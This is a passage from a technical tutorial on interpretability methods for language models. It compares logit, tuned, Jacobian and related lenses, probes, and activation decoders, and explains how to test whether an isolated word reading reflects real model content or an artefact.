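Gupta and colleagues tested for this fault in two ways. First, they compared each token's average probability under the early tuned lens with its average at the final layer. The two matched, but a lens that ignored its input and always returned the average output would match just as well. Second, they retrained the lens with the word "the" counting a thousandth as much in the loss. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers, which is hard to explain if the fitted vector alone put it there. The accounts are compatible if early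 activations carry very little information about the next word, because the best available prediction is then close to word frequency. In either case, a common word from a tuned lens in an early layer gives almost no information about the prompt.

### The Jacobian lens: average effects on present and future outputs

The J-lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, doesn't try to match the output. It measures how the output changes when the activation changes. Its matrix is

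J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t) ]

and b_ℓ is zero. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of sensitivities. Its entry in row i and column j gives how far the i-th number of the final vector at position t′ moves, per unit, when the j-th number of the activation at position t moves slightly. E is an average over three things:

1. **The position t of the activation.**
2. **Every position t′ from t onward.** An activation can affect what the model says several tokens later, and these later positions let the lens pick up words that the model isn't about to say immediately.
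3. **A corpus of prompts.** Anthropic used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text resembling the model's training data.

A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever the model is doing with that word in that prompt. Averaging over prompts separates the two.

The averaging can also make a word appear in the readout because of an effect that exists only in other kinds of text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving layer 23 one unit along some direction raises the score of " prison" by 2 in crime stories and has no effect on it in other text, and that crime stories make up a tenth of the corpus. The J-lens then assigns the direction its average effect, 0.2, on every prompt, including one about an assistant, where the true effect is zero. A researcher can check for this error by computing how sensitive the " prison" score is to that direction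 on the prompt itself.

There is a second approximation. A Jacobian describes small changes, but the lens multiplies it by the whole activation. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) examines when the averaged Jacobian comes close to the best possible readout, and looks for the error in the model's nonlinearity and in activations that don't follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The Gaussian condition matters because of a result called Stein's lemma, which the Anthropic paper uses to motivate another lens. For a Gaussian activation x with mean μ and covariance Σ, and a smooth output g that depends only on x,

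E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)]

The left side is the average causal effect, which the J-lens estimates. The right side is the slope of the best-fitting straight line, which depends only on correlations. A J-lens and a lens fitted by regression would give the same directions if real models met these conditions. Real models don't, so the two lenses can disagree and are worth comparing.

The J-lens also comes in different versions. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic measured effects on the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noisy artefacts to the readouts. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the published code skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where activations are atypical. A word ranked third under one version may rank fifteenth under another.

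The evidence that the J-lens finds real content is good. It beat the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six sets of prompts with known unspoken words, though only modestly on two. On questions like the Mars one, removing the J-lens's direction for the unspoken word disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction.

However, the test counted a word as recovered if it came near the top at any layer, and it did not penalise other words in the list. The test shows that the J-lens finds words researchers already knew to look for, but it doesn't measure how many of the other words, including surprising ones like " prison", are false. The paper acknowledges that some J-lens readouts make no sense even in the layers where the lens works best. Its possible explanations are noise in the averaging, concepts with no single-token name, and real content that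 the researchers failed to recognise.

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained hidden behaviours into Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and used lenses to turn the resulting changes in its weights into words. The J-lens gave the word that named the behaviour a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did in 10 of 12 settings. But it rarely gave a better rank once they combined the layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many of them, so a false J-lens word can appear at many layers.

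### The R-lens and the J++ lens

Computing a Jacobian means working backwards from the output through every later layer, and errors build up on the way. The R-lens changes only this backward computation. It treats the divisor in each normalisation step and part of each nonlinear function as constants, and where the network multiplies two signals together, it splits credit evenly between them. These rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing an output back to its causes.

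The R-lens reportedly produces fewer meaningless early-layer tokens, such as "euw", "zinho" and the Chinese word for "locking", and shows concepts sooner. It showed "basketball" at layer 4 for the word "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan, while the J-lens showed it only at layer 20. The layer at which a word first appears therefore depends partly on the lens, so a claim that the model "thinks of prison at layer 23" should include the name of the lens.

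The developers found no such improvement on the smallest models they tried. *U-Space* (2026), a study of where uncertainty arises in language models, compared the R-lens with a J-lens fitted on the same data. The two lenses' results rose and fell together across layers, and the R-lens was no better in the early layers.

The J++ lens followed in October 2026. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions in the fitting text contribute very noisy sensitivities, which corrupt the J-lens's average. They sort each layer's activations into clusters, compute a Jacobian J_(ℓ,i) for each cluster, and combine them with learned weights:

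J⁺⁺_ℓ = Σ_i w_(ℓ,i) J_(ℓ,i)

The version of the J++ lens that Petrowitsch and colleagues describe has eight clusters. Training sets the cluster weights so that the lens shows the unspoken step in test questions, such as "heart" when a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters with poor readouts. The lens also uses the R-lens's backward rules and, as a last step, filters spurious tokens from the readout.

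That last step matters for J-lens results from before October. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's need for a filter suggests that the lenses sometimes return words the activation doesn't support. Any striking word from an unfiltered J-lens could be one of these, so researchers should check it against the filtered tokens. A match makes the original reading much weaker evidence, though the filter can occasionally remove a correct word. A word that isn't among the filtered tokens may still be unsupported, because the filter covers only known problem words.

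Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds unspoken words more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, though they ask readers to treat the note like preliminary results at a lab meeting. Petrowitsch and colleagues provide some outside support. When they read the weight changes through the J++ lens, a word naming the hidden behaviour reached the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, and it ranked higher than with the J-lens in 11 of 12. The results were mixed for a method based on activations.

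A cleaner lens can also make chance hits more common. The earlier estimate of 16 striking words in the invented grid holds if all 150,000 tokens, including fragments, are equally likely. If a lens mostly returns the 20,000 or so tokens that are ordinary words, and all 300 striking words are among them, each slot has a probability of about 300/20,000 = 0.015 of holding a striking word, and the expected number across 8,000 slots rises to about 120. Training a lens to return sensible words tends to increase chance hits in this way, so a null baseline from one lens can't be used for another.

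### A J-lens that lost to the logit lens on GPT-2

The J-lens doesn't do well everywhere. The September 2026 forum post that reported the GPT-2 result on common tokens compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small. Its author wrote and tested a new version of the J-lens. With J_ℓ set to the identity, this version reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its sensitivities matched the effects of real nudges to within one part in a million.

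The author fitted the lens on 30 sequences and, for 60 new prompts, recorded where each lens ranked the token that the model went on to predict. The J-lens lost at all 11 layers. Its median rank was in the thousands in early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two, while the logit lens stayed between 1 and 43 throughout. Five changes failed to rescue it:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Fit on 150 sequences | J-lens loses at 11 of 11 layers |
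| Subtract the fixed output bias that favours common tokens | J-lens loses at 11 of 11; its median rank at the earliest layer falls from 2,759 to 40,992 |
| Keep only the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ | J-lens wins at 7 of 11, with nine different top tokens over 60 prompts, all filler |
| Skip the first 16 or 32 positions in fitting | J-lens loses at 11 of 11; its typical early rank improves from 8,320 to 1,937 and 408 |
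| Use GPT-2 medium | J-lens loses at 22 of 23 layers; the author counts the other as a win, although the reported ranks there are 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens |

The apparent improvement in the third row came from a lens whose output barely depended on the prompt. The remaining entries in its matrix belonged to two of GPT-2's outlier dimensions, whose values are huge for almost any text. Multiplying by such a matrix gives nearly the same result for every prompt, so the lens produces nearly the same list of tokens. The list scored well on average because filler is often the next token or close to it. Counting the distinct top tokens over a few dozen varied prompts takes minutes and reveals the problem.

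The J-lens's 11 losses out of 11 are weaker evidence against it than they appear, because the test was next-token prediction. Anthropic also found it the worst of the three lenses at this task, behind the logit lens through most of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Anthropic considers this a feature because the lens should show what the model is working with, not only what it will say next. The post never tested whether the J-lens recovers known unspoken words such as "Mars".

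It did include a test closer to the lens's purpose, which scored the tokens one to five places ahead. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens was behind by 8 to 9 nats (natural-log units of probability) at every distance, a factor of at least 3,000 in probability. This is a poor result, although fitting a J-lens does not calibrate its probabilities. On GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats one token ahead to 7.3 at five, but it was smaller than on GPT-2 small at every distance. This contradicts the author's description of the gap as widening with model size.

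The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, and both versions are tiny by current standards. The post had no formal review, and the author used AI to help write all the code. Its most useful result may be the effect of skipping early positions, which improved the J-lens's early ranks on GPT-2 about twentyfold. The Anthropic researchers found no meaningful improvement from excluding the first several tokens for Sonnet 4.5, so settings that work on one model need to be tested before they can be trusted on another.

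### Refitting the lens on other text

Every lens here except the logit lens depends on the text used to fit it. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) measured this effect for the J-lens on Ministral-3-8B, an open model. It compared the top tokens that different lenses gave for the same activations, with each lens fitted on a separate set of 100 web texts in either English or Chinese. Two lenses fitted on the same language gave different top tokens on 1 to 10% of prompts, depending on the layer, while an English and a Chinese lens differed on 64 to 100%.

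Tripling the amount of text left the disagreement between languages about the same, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain it. Much of the disagreement is probably about which language the word is in, not its meaning. It disappeared for digits and proper nouns, where the expected token is the same in both languages. A lens fitted on Chinese that shows the Chinese word for "prison" therefore supports the English reading. The 1 to 10% figure applies only to the top-ranked word, and a word ranked third could easily be less stable.

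The lens also has to be fitted on the right model. The ready-made J-lens for Gemma was fitted on the base model, before instruction training. *Silent Dissent* refitted it on the instruction-tuned version, using 100 Wikipedia passages, and kept the base-model lens as a second readout. It also subtracted the hit rate of an unrelated control entity, so a lens that made every name more likely to appear would not score higher.

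### Cross-checking one reading

For the invented cell at layer 23, these checks take the following order:

1. Write down what will count as agreement, for instance " prison" or one of five listed synonyms and translations in the top ten at layer 23.
2. Test each lens on the same model with a few dozen prompts whose unspoken word is known. Count how often it finds the word and how many distinct top tokens it gives. Discard a lens that fails.
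3. Read the cell with a lens built on a different assumption. The finder used a logit lens, so a J-lens is a good choice. A J++ lens would do as well, but using both adds little because they share most of their construction.
4. Refit the J-lens on two or three separate sets of text in the same language, and once on text of another kind, such as dialogue in place of encyclopedia articles. The logit lens has nothing to refit.
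5. Run all the lenses on the null-baseline prompts and count how often they show " prison" together.

| Outcome | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Logit lens and all J-lens fits show " prison" | The activation points towards the word; an echo of the prompt remains possible |
| Only the logit lens shows it | Layer 23 uses other coordinates, and " prison" is an artefact |
| Only the J-lens fits show it | The logit lens can't read this layer, or the J-lens favours the word in general; the baseline prompts tell these apart |
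| It comes and goes between J-lens fits | The fitting text produced it, or the word is near the cut-off |
| Only a tuned lens shows it | The model may be about to say it |

Agreement between lenses is most convincing in layers where they usually disagree. In the last few layers of Sonnet 4.5, all three lenses converge on the next token, so a shared word there is no more convincing than a word from one lens.

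Even at layer 23, the lenses don't provide independent evidence, because they all read the same activation and finish by multiplying by the same unembedding. If the unembedding's row for " prison" is unusually long, or points in a direction that many activations share, every lens will tend to rank the word too high. The fifth step measures this. Suppose two lenses each show " prison" on 12 of 1,000 unrelated prompts. If their errors were independent, both would show it on about one prompt in 7,000. If both show it on 8 of the 1,000, requiring both to show it removes only a third of each lens's false alarms.

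One lens in the Anthropic paper doesn't use the unembedding. To build a "template" for a word, the researchers asked Claude to write passages that end just before the word would naturally come, and averaged the model's activations at that point. They then subtracted the average over all the other words and corrected for directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. A template for " prison" takes a few hundred runs of the model, and its match with layer 23 doesn't depend on the " prison" row of the unembedding. Like the tuned lens, template lenses sometimes jump ahead to the answer. A small set of words also appeared on many transcripts where they were irrelevant, so the " prison" template needs the same baseline prompts as the other lenses.

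## Whether a reading at one layer should appear at its neighbours

Every cross-check so far rereads the same cell. The other 39 layers at the last position are also evidence, because " prison" did not top the list at any of them. How much this counts against the finder depends on how much an activation changes from one layer to the next.

### Why content usually persists

A layer adds to the residual stream without erasing what was there. Let x be the vector before a layer, u everything the layer adds, and w the unembedding row for " prison". Under the logit lens, the word's score before normalisation goes from w · x to

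w · (x + u) = w · x + w · u

A word's score at one layer carries over in full to the next, which changes it only by what it adds along that word's direction. If " prison" rises sharply in the ranking at layer 23 and drops back at layer 24, then either layer 24 removed almost exactly what layer 23 had added, or many other words overtook it.

The whole vector changes gradually for the same reason. If a layer adds a vector u that is perpendicular to x and r times as long, the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after the layer is 1/√(1 + r²). With an illustrative r of 0.3, the similarity is 0.96 after one layer. It is 0.77 after six layers if each adds a vector 0.3 times as long as the current one and perpendicular to both the current vector and the original x. Real values of r differ between layers and are easy to measure.

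Content that the model holds at layer 23 should usually be detectable to some degree at layers 22 and 24. The reverse inference, from similar readings at all three layers to content that the model holds, is weaker because a lens that misreads layer 23 will probably misread its neighbours in the same way.

### How a word can surface at one layer only

When a reading appears at one layer but not at its neighbours, the most common reason is probably the display cut-off. If the scores of the 150,000 tokens in a cell follow a bell curve, a token needs to rise by only a tenth of a standard deviation to move from rank 12 to rank 8, which brings it into a top-ten list. Gupta and colleagues give an example from Pythia-6.9B. On multiple-choice questions, the four answer letters had reached the top ranks by the middle of the model. After that, in averages over many questions, the letter in first place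 kept changing. Someone who recorded only the top token would see each letter come and go, although all four stayed near the top.

Normalisation can also make a reading appear at one layer and not at the next. The norm step divides the vector by its own size, which divides every token's score by the same number. This keeps the tokens in the same order but changes their probabilities. If the top token scores 10 and " prison" scores 6, the top token is about 55 times as likely. If both scores are halved, it is only about 7 times as likely. A tool that shows only tokens above some probability can therefore display " prison" at one layer and hide it at the next, even though its rank hasn't changed. In models like GPT-2, the lens also adds a different fixed amount to each token's score, so the ranks can change too, because the fixed amounts matter more when the rest of the score shrinks.

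A few very large dimensions can also decide the ranking. GPT-2 has such outlier dimensions, and they spoiled one of the J-lens versions tested on it. Suppose 4,000 ordinary dimensions have values of about 1, one has a value of 500, and the entries in each token's row are around 0.02. The ordinary dimensions together spread the tokens' scores by about 0.02 × √4,000, or 1.3, while the large one spreads them by 0.02 × 500 = 10. The large dimension then mostly determines the list, and a change in its value at layer 23 reshuffles the whole list. Setting that dimension to zero before applying the lens shows whether " prison" depended on it.

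Finally, a later layer may overwrite the ranking. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) analysed the feed-forward network in the last layer of GPT-2 small. At the 77,950 positions where seven neurons that mark predictable text were all active, the network moved the correct next token into first place 7,674 times and out of first place 3,530 times, which together is about one position in seven. When the text was less predictable, five other neurons pushed towards "the", "and" and similar words, which Balogh calls a vocabulary reset. Such a reset could push " prison" off the list without removing anything from the vector. But Balogh found nothing comparable in GPT-2 small's earlier layers, so a reset is a poor explanation for a word that vanishes at layer 24 of 40.

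### What a lens shows at different depths

How long a word should last also depends on where it appears. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* divides Claude Sonnet 4.5 into an early, a middle and a late stretch, with boundaries at roughly 38% and 92% of the depth. Several measurements of the J-lens's readouts change at about the same places:

- Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and large when a few tokens stand far above the rest. It stays near zero for the first third of the model, so no word there really stands out. It then rises, and falls again in the last few layers.
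- The lens's top tokens almost never match the model's next token in the early layers. The match improves slowly through the middle and jumps at the end. In the citrus experiment, the list for the middle of "crookedly" switched in the final layers from fruit to "edly", the rest of the word.
- In the middle stretch, the top token at one position tends to be the top token at nearby positions too. In the early and late stretches this happens little more often than it would with the positions shuffled.

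All three measurements use the J-lens, so a lens that can't read early layers would produce the same early pattern as a model with nothing there to read. The Anthropic researchers also ran a test without a lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of the input vectors for two countries. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as they changed the blend. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This shows that something in the model changes around that depth, but it can't rule out readable content in earlier layers. The switch became sharp over a range of layers, from roughly 21% to 42% of the depth.

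Gupta and colleagues found that when a token outside the thousand most common ranked first at layer 1 under the tuned lens, it almost always ranked lower at the output.

If the same percentages hold in the invented model, and they may not, its middle stretch runs from about layer 15 to layer 37. Layer 23 is well inside that range, so content there should persist across neighbouring layers. The finder used the logit lens, which became readable at about this depth in the Mars example. Real content should therefore get easier to read with this lens after layer 23, so if the word is real content, its absence from layers 25 to 30 is harder to explain than its absence from layers 15 to 20.

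Absence at a neighbouring position means less than absence at a neighbouring layer. The Anthropic researchers had the model copy out a sentence while thinking about both citrus fruits and farm animals. Words for both filled the list at "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", but neither topic appeared at the next word, "on". When they replaced the animals with a sum, the fruit appeared at "ook" and the answer to the sum at "on". At tokens where one of the two was in the top ten, the other was also in the top ten only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that measured each task on its own prompt. The model was presumably working on both tasks throughout the sentence, but a reader who looked at one token would have found only one of them.

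### Intermediate results that come and go

Real content can also appear in only a narrow range of layers. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which requires computing 21 and then 42, and it correctly answered 49. At the final position, the J-lens ranked 21 highest at around 71% of the model's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the last layers.

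They checked this order with an intervention that didn't use the lens. For each step, they averaged the activations over many prompts where the step had its true value, and separately over prompts where it had some other value. They then added the difference between the two averages to the activation at a single layer. Changing 21 altered the final answer only at around 71% of the model's depth. Changing 42 altered it at around 79%, and changing 49 did so only in the last few layers. These depths roughly match where the lens showed each number.

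This is good evidence against a rule that real content must fill many layers. It is weaker evidence about single layers, because the researchers plotted 25 evenly spaced layers, about four percentage points apart. The peaks for 21 and 42 are therefore two plotted layers apart. In a model with 100 layers, a word that appears only at the 71% mark could occupy as many as seven layers. If a tool reads every s-th layer, a word that lasts for s layers or fewer appears at most once. The Anthropic researchers note that skipping layers exaggerates how sharp the boundaries between the three stretches look. The person who found " prison" read all 40 layers, so skipped layers can't explain why the word appeared only once.

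The three numbers were all absent for the first third of the model, then rose in the ranking together before they separated. Some of that shared rise may only mean that the model was predicting a number, which could be tested by checking whether other two-digit numbers rose as well. In Sonnet 4.5's activations for the same sum, near misses such as "twent", 26 and 29 appeared alongside 21. An idea that is still forming can first appear as a related word or number, so the search should include those too.

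Different layers may also hold different words. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, about six of the words it had read so far appeared in the J-lens's top 25 in at least one of the middle layers, but only one or two appeared at any single layer. The Anthropic researchers take this as a sign that the model spreads its content across layers. Part of the difference must arise because the larger count uses each word's best rank across many layers, which is never worse than its rank at any one of them.

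### Drawing the rank curve

The Anthropic researchers gave J-lens readouts to an automated auditor, warned it that "Single-layer noise happens", and advised it to trust ideas that recur across layers or nearby positions. In that experiment the tool returned only one layer, so the auditor could check only positions. A top-ten list makes the advice hard to follow, because an item at rank 11 and one at rank 9,000 are both missing from it.

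The remedy is to save the score of " prison" at every layer and position and plot it. Ranks need a logarithmic scale. Raw scores from different cells aren't comparable, since normalisation divides each cell by a different number, so it helps to standardise them:

z = (s − mean) / standard deviation

with the mean and standard deviation taken over all the tokens in the cell. Dividing every score in a cell by the same number leaves z unchanged.

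The plot should include the control words and a few relatives of " prison", such as " jail" and " locked". The control words should match " prison" in part of speech as well as frequency. Gupta and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which a model's eventual output token passed a given rank, and punctuation and function words passed it well before nouns and verbs. They also recorded the last time the token crossed the threshold. Comparing the two layers is useful because a word that briefly enters the top ten has arrived under the first measure but not under the second.

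A simple measure of how isolated a peak is compares each layer with the better of its two neighbours:

D = max over ℓ of [ z_ℓ − max(z_(ℓ−1), z_(ℓ+1)) ]

If many control words have a D as large as that of " prison", spikes are common in this model and this one needs no special explanation. If none do, the result is still weaker evidence than it seems, since the finder picked " prison" because it spiked.

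Anyone who wants to summarise the whole curve in one number has to choose the statistic beforehand. A lone spike can determine the best rank over all layers. It has little effect on the median rank, but the median would also miss something as brief as the 21 in the sum. The Anthropic paper uses both statistics, in different experiments.

The first few positions need a separate plot. Their activations can be many times larger than the others, and comparing each vector's length with the prompt's median will show this. In a chat prompt, the opening formatting tokens are also the same every time. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the activations at these tokens are identical whatever the user writes. If the first four of the invented prompt's 20 tokens are formatting of this kind, 160 of the 800 cells give the same list for every prompt, and a striking word in any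 of them can't be about assistants.

### Two curves for " prison"

Here are two invented curves for the last position. In both, " prison" is in the top ten only at layer 23. The z values assume that the scores are normally distributed.

| Layer | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual curve: rank | 40 | 24 | 12 | 3 | 11 | 22 | 40 |
| Gradual curve: z | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
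| Sudden curve: rank | 9,000 | 8,700 | 9,400 | 3 | 9,100 | 8,800 | 9,300 |
| Sudden curve: z | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

On the gradual curve, D at layer 23 is about 0.3. The word was near the top for at least seven layers and looked isolated only because of the cut-off at ten, so the finder should describe the whole stretch rather than layer 23 alone. The curve makes a glitch confined to one cell unlikely, but an echo of "never leaves the building" would produce the same curve, and so would a lens that favours " prison" throughout the middle of the model. The control words and unrelated prompts are needed to test whether the lens has that bias.

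The sudden curve has a D of about 2.6, and it is much more suspicious. Layer 23 would have to lift " prison" past more than 9,000 tokens and layer 24 would have to undo it. Even the numbers in the sum climbed before they peaked. A few quick checks can find the cause:

- See whether control words spike at layer 23 as well. If they do, the layer is odd and the word isn't.
- Set the largest dimensions to zero and read the cell again.
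- Multiply w separately by what attention added at layer 23 and by what the feed-forward network added, then do the same for layer 24. If neither layer added or removed much along w, the other tokens moved and " prison" stayed roughly where it was.
- If a J-lens also shows the spike, apply layer 22's matrix to layer 23's activation, and the other way round. A spike that follows the matrix comes from the fitting.

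A spike that passes all four checks would mean that one layer wrote " prison" and the next removed it. A model could use a word that briefly, but whoever found the spike would need to see it on other prompts about assistants before relying on it.

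## Trained classifiers and decoders that write text

A lens returns words for any activation, and the person reading them decides afterwards which ones are striking. With a probe, the researcher names the property beforehand, so they don't choose from a list of 300 words, but they can still choose the layer. Researchers usually train one probe per layer and plot the accuracies, so the isolated output is a peak at one layer. With a decoder that writes text, the researcher again decides afterwards which words are striking, and the decoder returns whole sentences, which may include details that the activation doesn't contain.

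### Training and testing a linear probe

Suppose, still in the invented case, that the finder follows up " prison" with a probe for captivity. They write 500 short sentences, half about people held against their will (label 1) and half about people who are free to go (label 0). They run each sentence through the model and save the activation h at layer 23 in the last position. A linear probe turns h into a probability:

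p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here w is a direction in the activations and b is a single number. Training adjusts both so that p is close to 1 for the captives and close to 0 for the others. The finder trains the probe on 400 of the sentences and counts how often it is right on the other 100. When each activation has 4,000 numbers, a linear probe can usually fit 400 training sentences perfectly even if their labels are random, so only the accuracy on held-out sentences is informative.

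High accuracy on the held-out sentences shows that a classifier can extract information about captivity from layer 23, but not that the model uses this information. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention, because training found w using labels that the model never received, and later layers need not respond to that direction.

Imbalanced labels can also make a useless probe look good. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained classifiers to detect which of 512 rare words a text contained. The classifiers reached a low training loss by always predicting "absent". Balancing the labels, or reporting AUC instead of accuracy, exposes this failure.

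### The best of 32 layers

A peak can appear even when no layer contains anything. Take a model with 32 layers, a balanced test set of 100 sentences, and a property about which the activations carry no information. Each probe is then guessing, and its accuracy varies around 50% with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 points. The largest of 32 independent values from a bell curve lies, on average, 2.07 standard deviations above the middle, so the best layer should score about 50 + 2.07 × 5, or roughly 60%. If a researcher had picked one layer in advance, it would have had a 2.8% chance of reaching 60%. The chance that at least one of 32 layers does so is about 60%.

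The real inflation is smaller, because the layers aren't independent and all the probes are tested on the same sentences. But the search is often wider. Trying five token positions at each layer makes 160 probes, and the best of 160 independent probes would average about 63%.

Selecting the best layer also distorts the results of working probes. If every layer has a true accuracy of 70%, the best of 32 will average nearly 80%, and the plot will show a peak even though the layers are equally good. A claim that one layer is better than its neighbour therefore needs a comparison on the same sentences. Suppose layer 19 gets 76 right and layer 20 gets 69, with 12 sentences right only at layer 19 and 5 only at layer 20. If the two layers were equally good, those 17 sentences would split at least that unevenly about 14% of the time, so the 7-point gap is weak evidence that layer 19 is better.

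Choosing the layer on separate data removes the inflation. The finder trains on 300 sentences, uses another 100 to choose the layer, and measures only that layer on the last 100. If no layer is informative, the chosen layer still scores about 60% on the sentences used to choose it, but it averages 50% on the last 100 because the luck that got it chosen doesn't carry over to new sentences. With little data, a researcher can rotate the three roles among the sentences and average the results. Near-copies of a sentence have to stay in the same group, or the probe can do well by recognising them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions the same inflation in brain imaging, where non-independent analyses inflated correlations between brain and behaviour.

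### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also pass an honest test by doing most of the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this goes on. They used ELMo, an early language model, and probed it for 45 part-of-speech tags. For comparison they built a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the only way to do well is to identify the word and memorise its tag. They then defined

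selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units, layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The larger probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and could have memorised nearly everything. The comparison between layers is more relevant to isolated peaks. The probe on layer 1 is more accurate, but the probe on layer 2 is more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 may give higher accuracy only because words are easier to identify there, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech.

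*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task for giving each word the same tag everywhere, when a word such as "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. It argues that the best solution is therefore pure memorisation and that the task looks nothing like language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe scores worse on this measure if it needs a lot of training data or a complicated rule.

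*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still uses the same formula and takes high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the property. This conclusion is too strong, because a control task only tests for the shortcut it was built around. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so position is the obvious shortcut, and the study has two controls for it. One gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can solve it only by detecting position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average AUC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another,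 so they detect more than position.

The captivity probe needs a control for whether people are indoors or outdoors. If most of the captives in the 500 sentences are indoors and most of the free people are outdoors, the researcher can shuffle the labels separately within the indoor and outdoor sentences and retrain the probe. If it scores as well on the shuffled labels, it has learned to distinguish indoor sentences from outdoor ones.

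### Probes on new data

Held-out sentences usually come from the same source as the training sentences, so they share the same incidental features. In *A topic detector, not a lie detector*, for example, most of the probe's signal for concealment came from prompts that merely concerned China. A captivity probe trained on sentences about people may work perfectly on new sentences about people and still give a meaningless score for an assistant.

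Probes also go out of date when the model changes. Dingeto tracked probes while a model continued training, and their performance fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Probes applied to a copy of the model trained from a different random start performed at chance in all six pairs. The information was still there, since a linear map fitted between the old and new activations, without any labels, restored the probes in all nine cases. A probe that fails on an updated model is therefore poor evidence that the content has gone, and a high score from a probe trained on an earlier version may mean nothing. Whoever found the reading should retrain the probe on the new version, or fit such a map, before comparing the two versions.

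### Three ways to get a sentence from an activation

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) can use an ordinary language model as the decoder. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The researcher runs the prompt of interest, copies the activation at its last token, and pastes it into a second model's run on an unfinished sentence such as "The name of the city is". The second model's continuation is the readout. If the second model is a copy of the first, it needs no training. In the usual evaluation, the researcher pastes the activation into each layer of the second model in turn and counts a success if any output contains the answer. With 32 layers, this gives 32 attempts, which inflates the score much as choosing the best of 32 probes does.

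*Activation oracles* answer questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the decoder a prompt with a few placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. After the decoder's second layer, they add the activation v to the vector h at each placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The decoder is trained on about a million examples with known answers, including questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words just before or after the point where the activation was taken.

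In *Natural language autoencoders*, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two models together. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that contains no question, with the activation replacing one token's input vector, and writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor tries to reproduce the original activation h from these passages alone. The closer its reconstruction ĥ is to h, measured by ‖h − ĥ‖², the higher the verbaliser's reward. Both models first train on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, so that the verbaliser starts out writing readable English. The trained autoencoders recover 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

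### Details that come from the decoder

A decoder is a language model, so it can produce a plausible sentence whatever it receives. To test where the content comes from, Li and colleagues trained a model on biographies of made-up people and had decoders describe its activations. One decoder, a question-answering predecessor of the activation oracles, named the right country for 72% of people whose details matched the stereotypes attached to their names. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, accuracy fell to 3%. With fantasy names and details, accuracy fell to zero for country and every other attribute, and Patchscopes also scored zero.

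They also reversed the test by training the decoder on the fantasy biographies and giving it activations from a target model that had never encountered them. The decoder still got 12 to 50% of the answers right, depending on the method and the attribute. The activations could not have contained the biographical facts, so the correct answers came from the decoder's own training or from luck.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with better decoders, oracles that had no prior exposure to the fine-tuned model, and got somewhat better results. Accuracy on open questions averaged about 14% for three open models, against 5% for an untrained decoder, and reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles couldn't have learned these facts elsewhere, so some of their correct answers must have come from the activations. Most of their answers were still wrong, and the researchers warn that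 the oracles often answer when their confidence is low. Some of the errors may come from the models being read, which answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but were near chance on yes-or-no versions, so the facts may not have been firmly stored.

### Confabulation by natural language autoencoders

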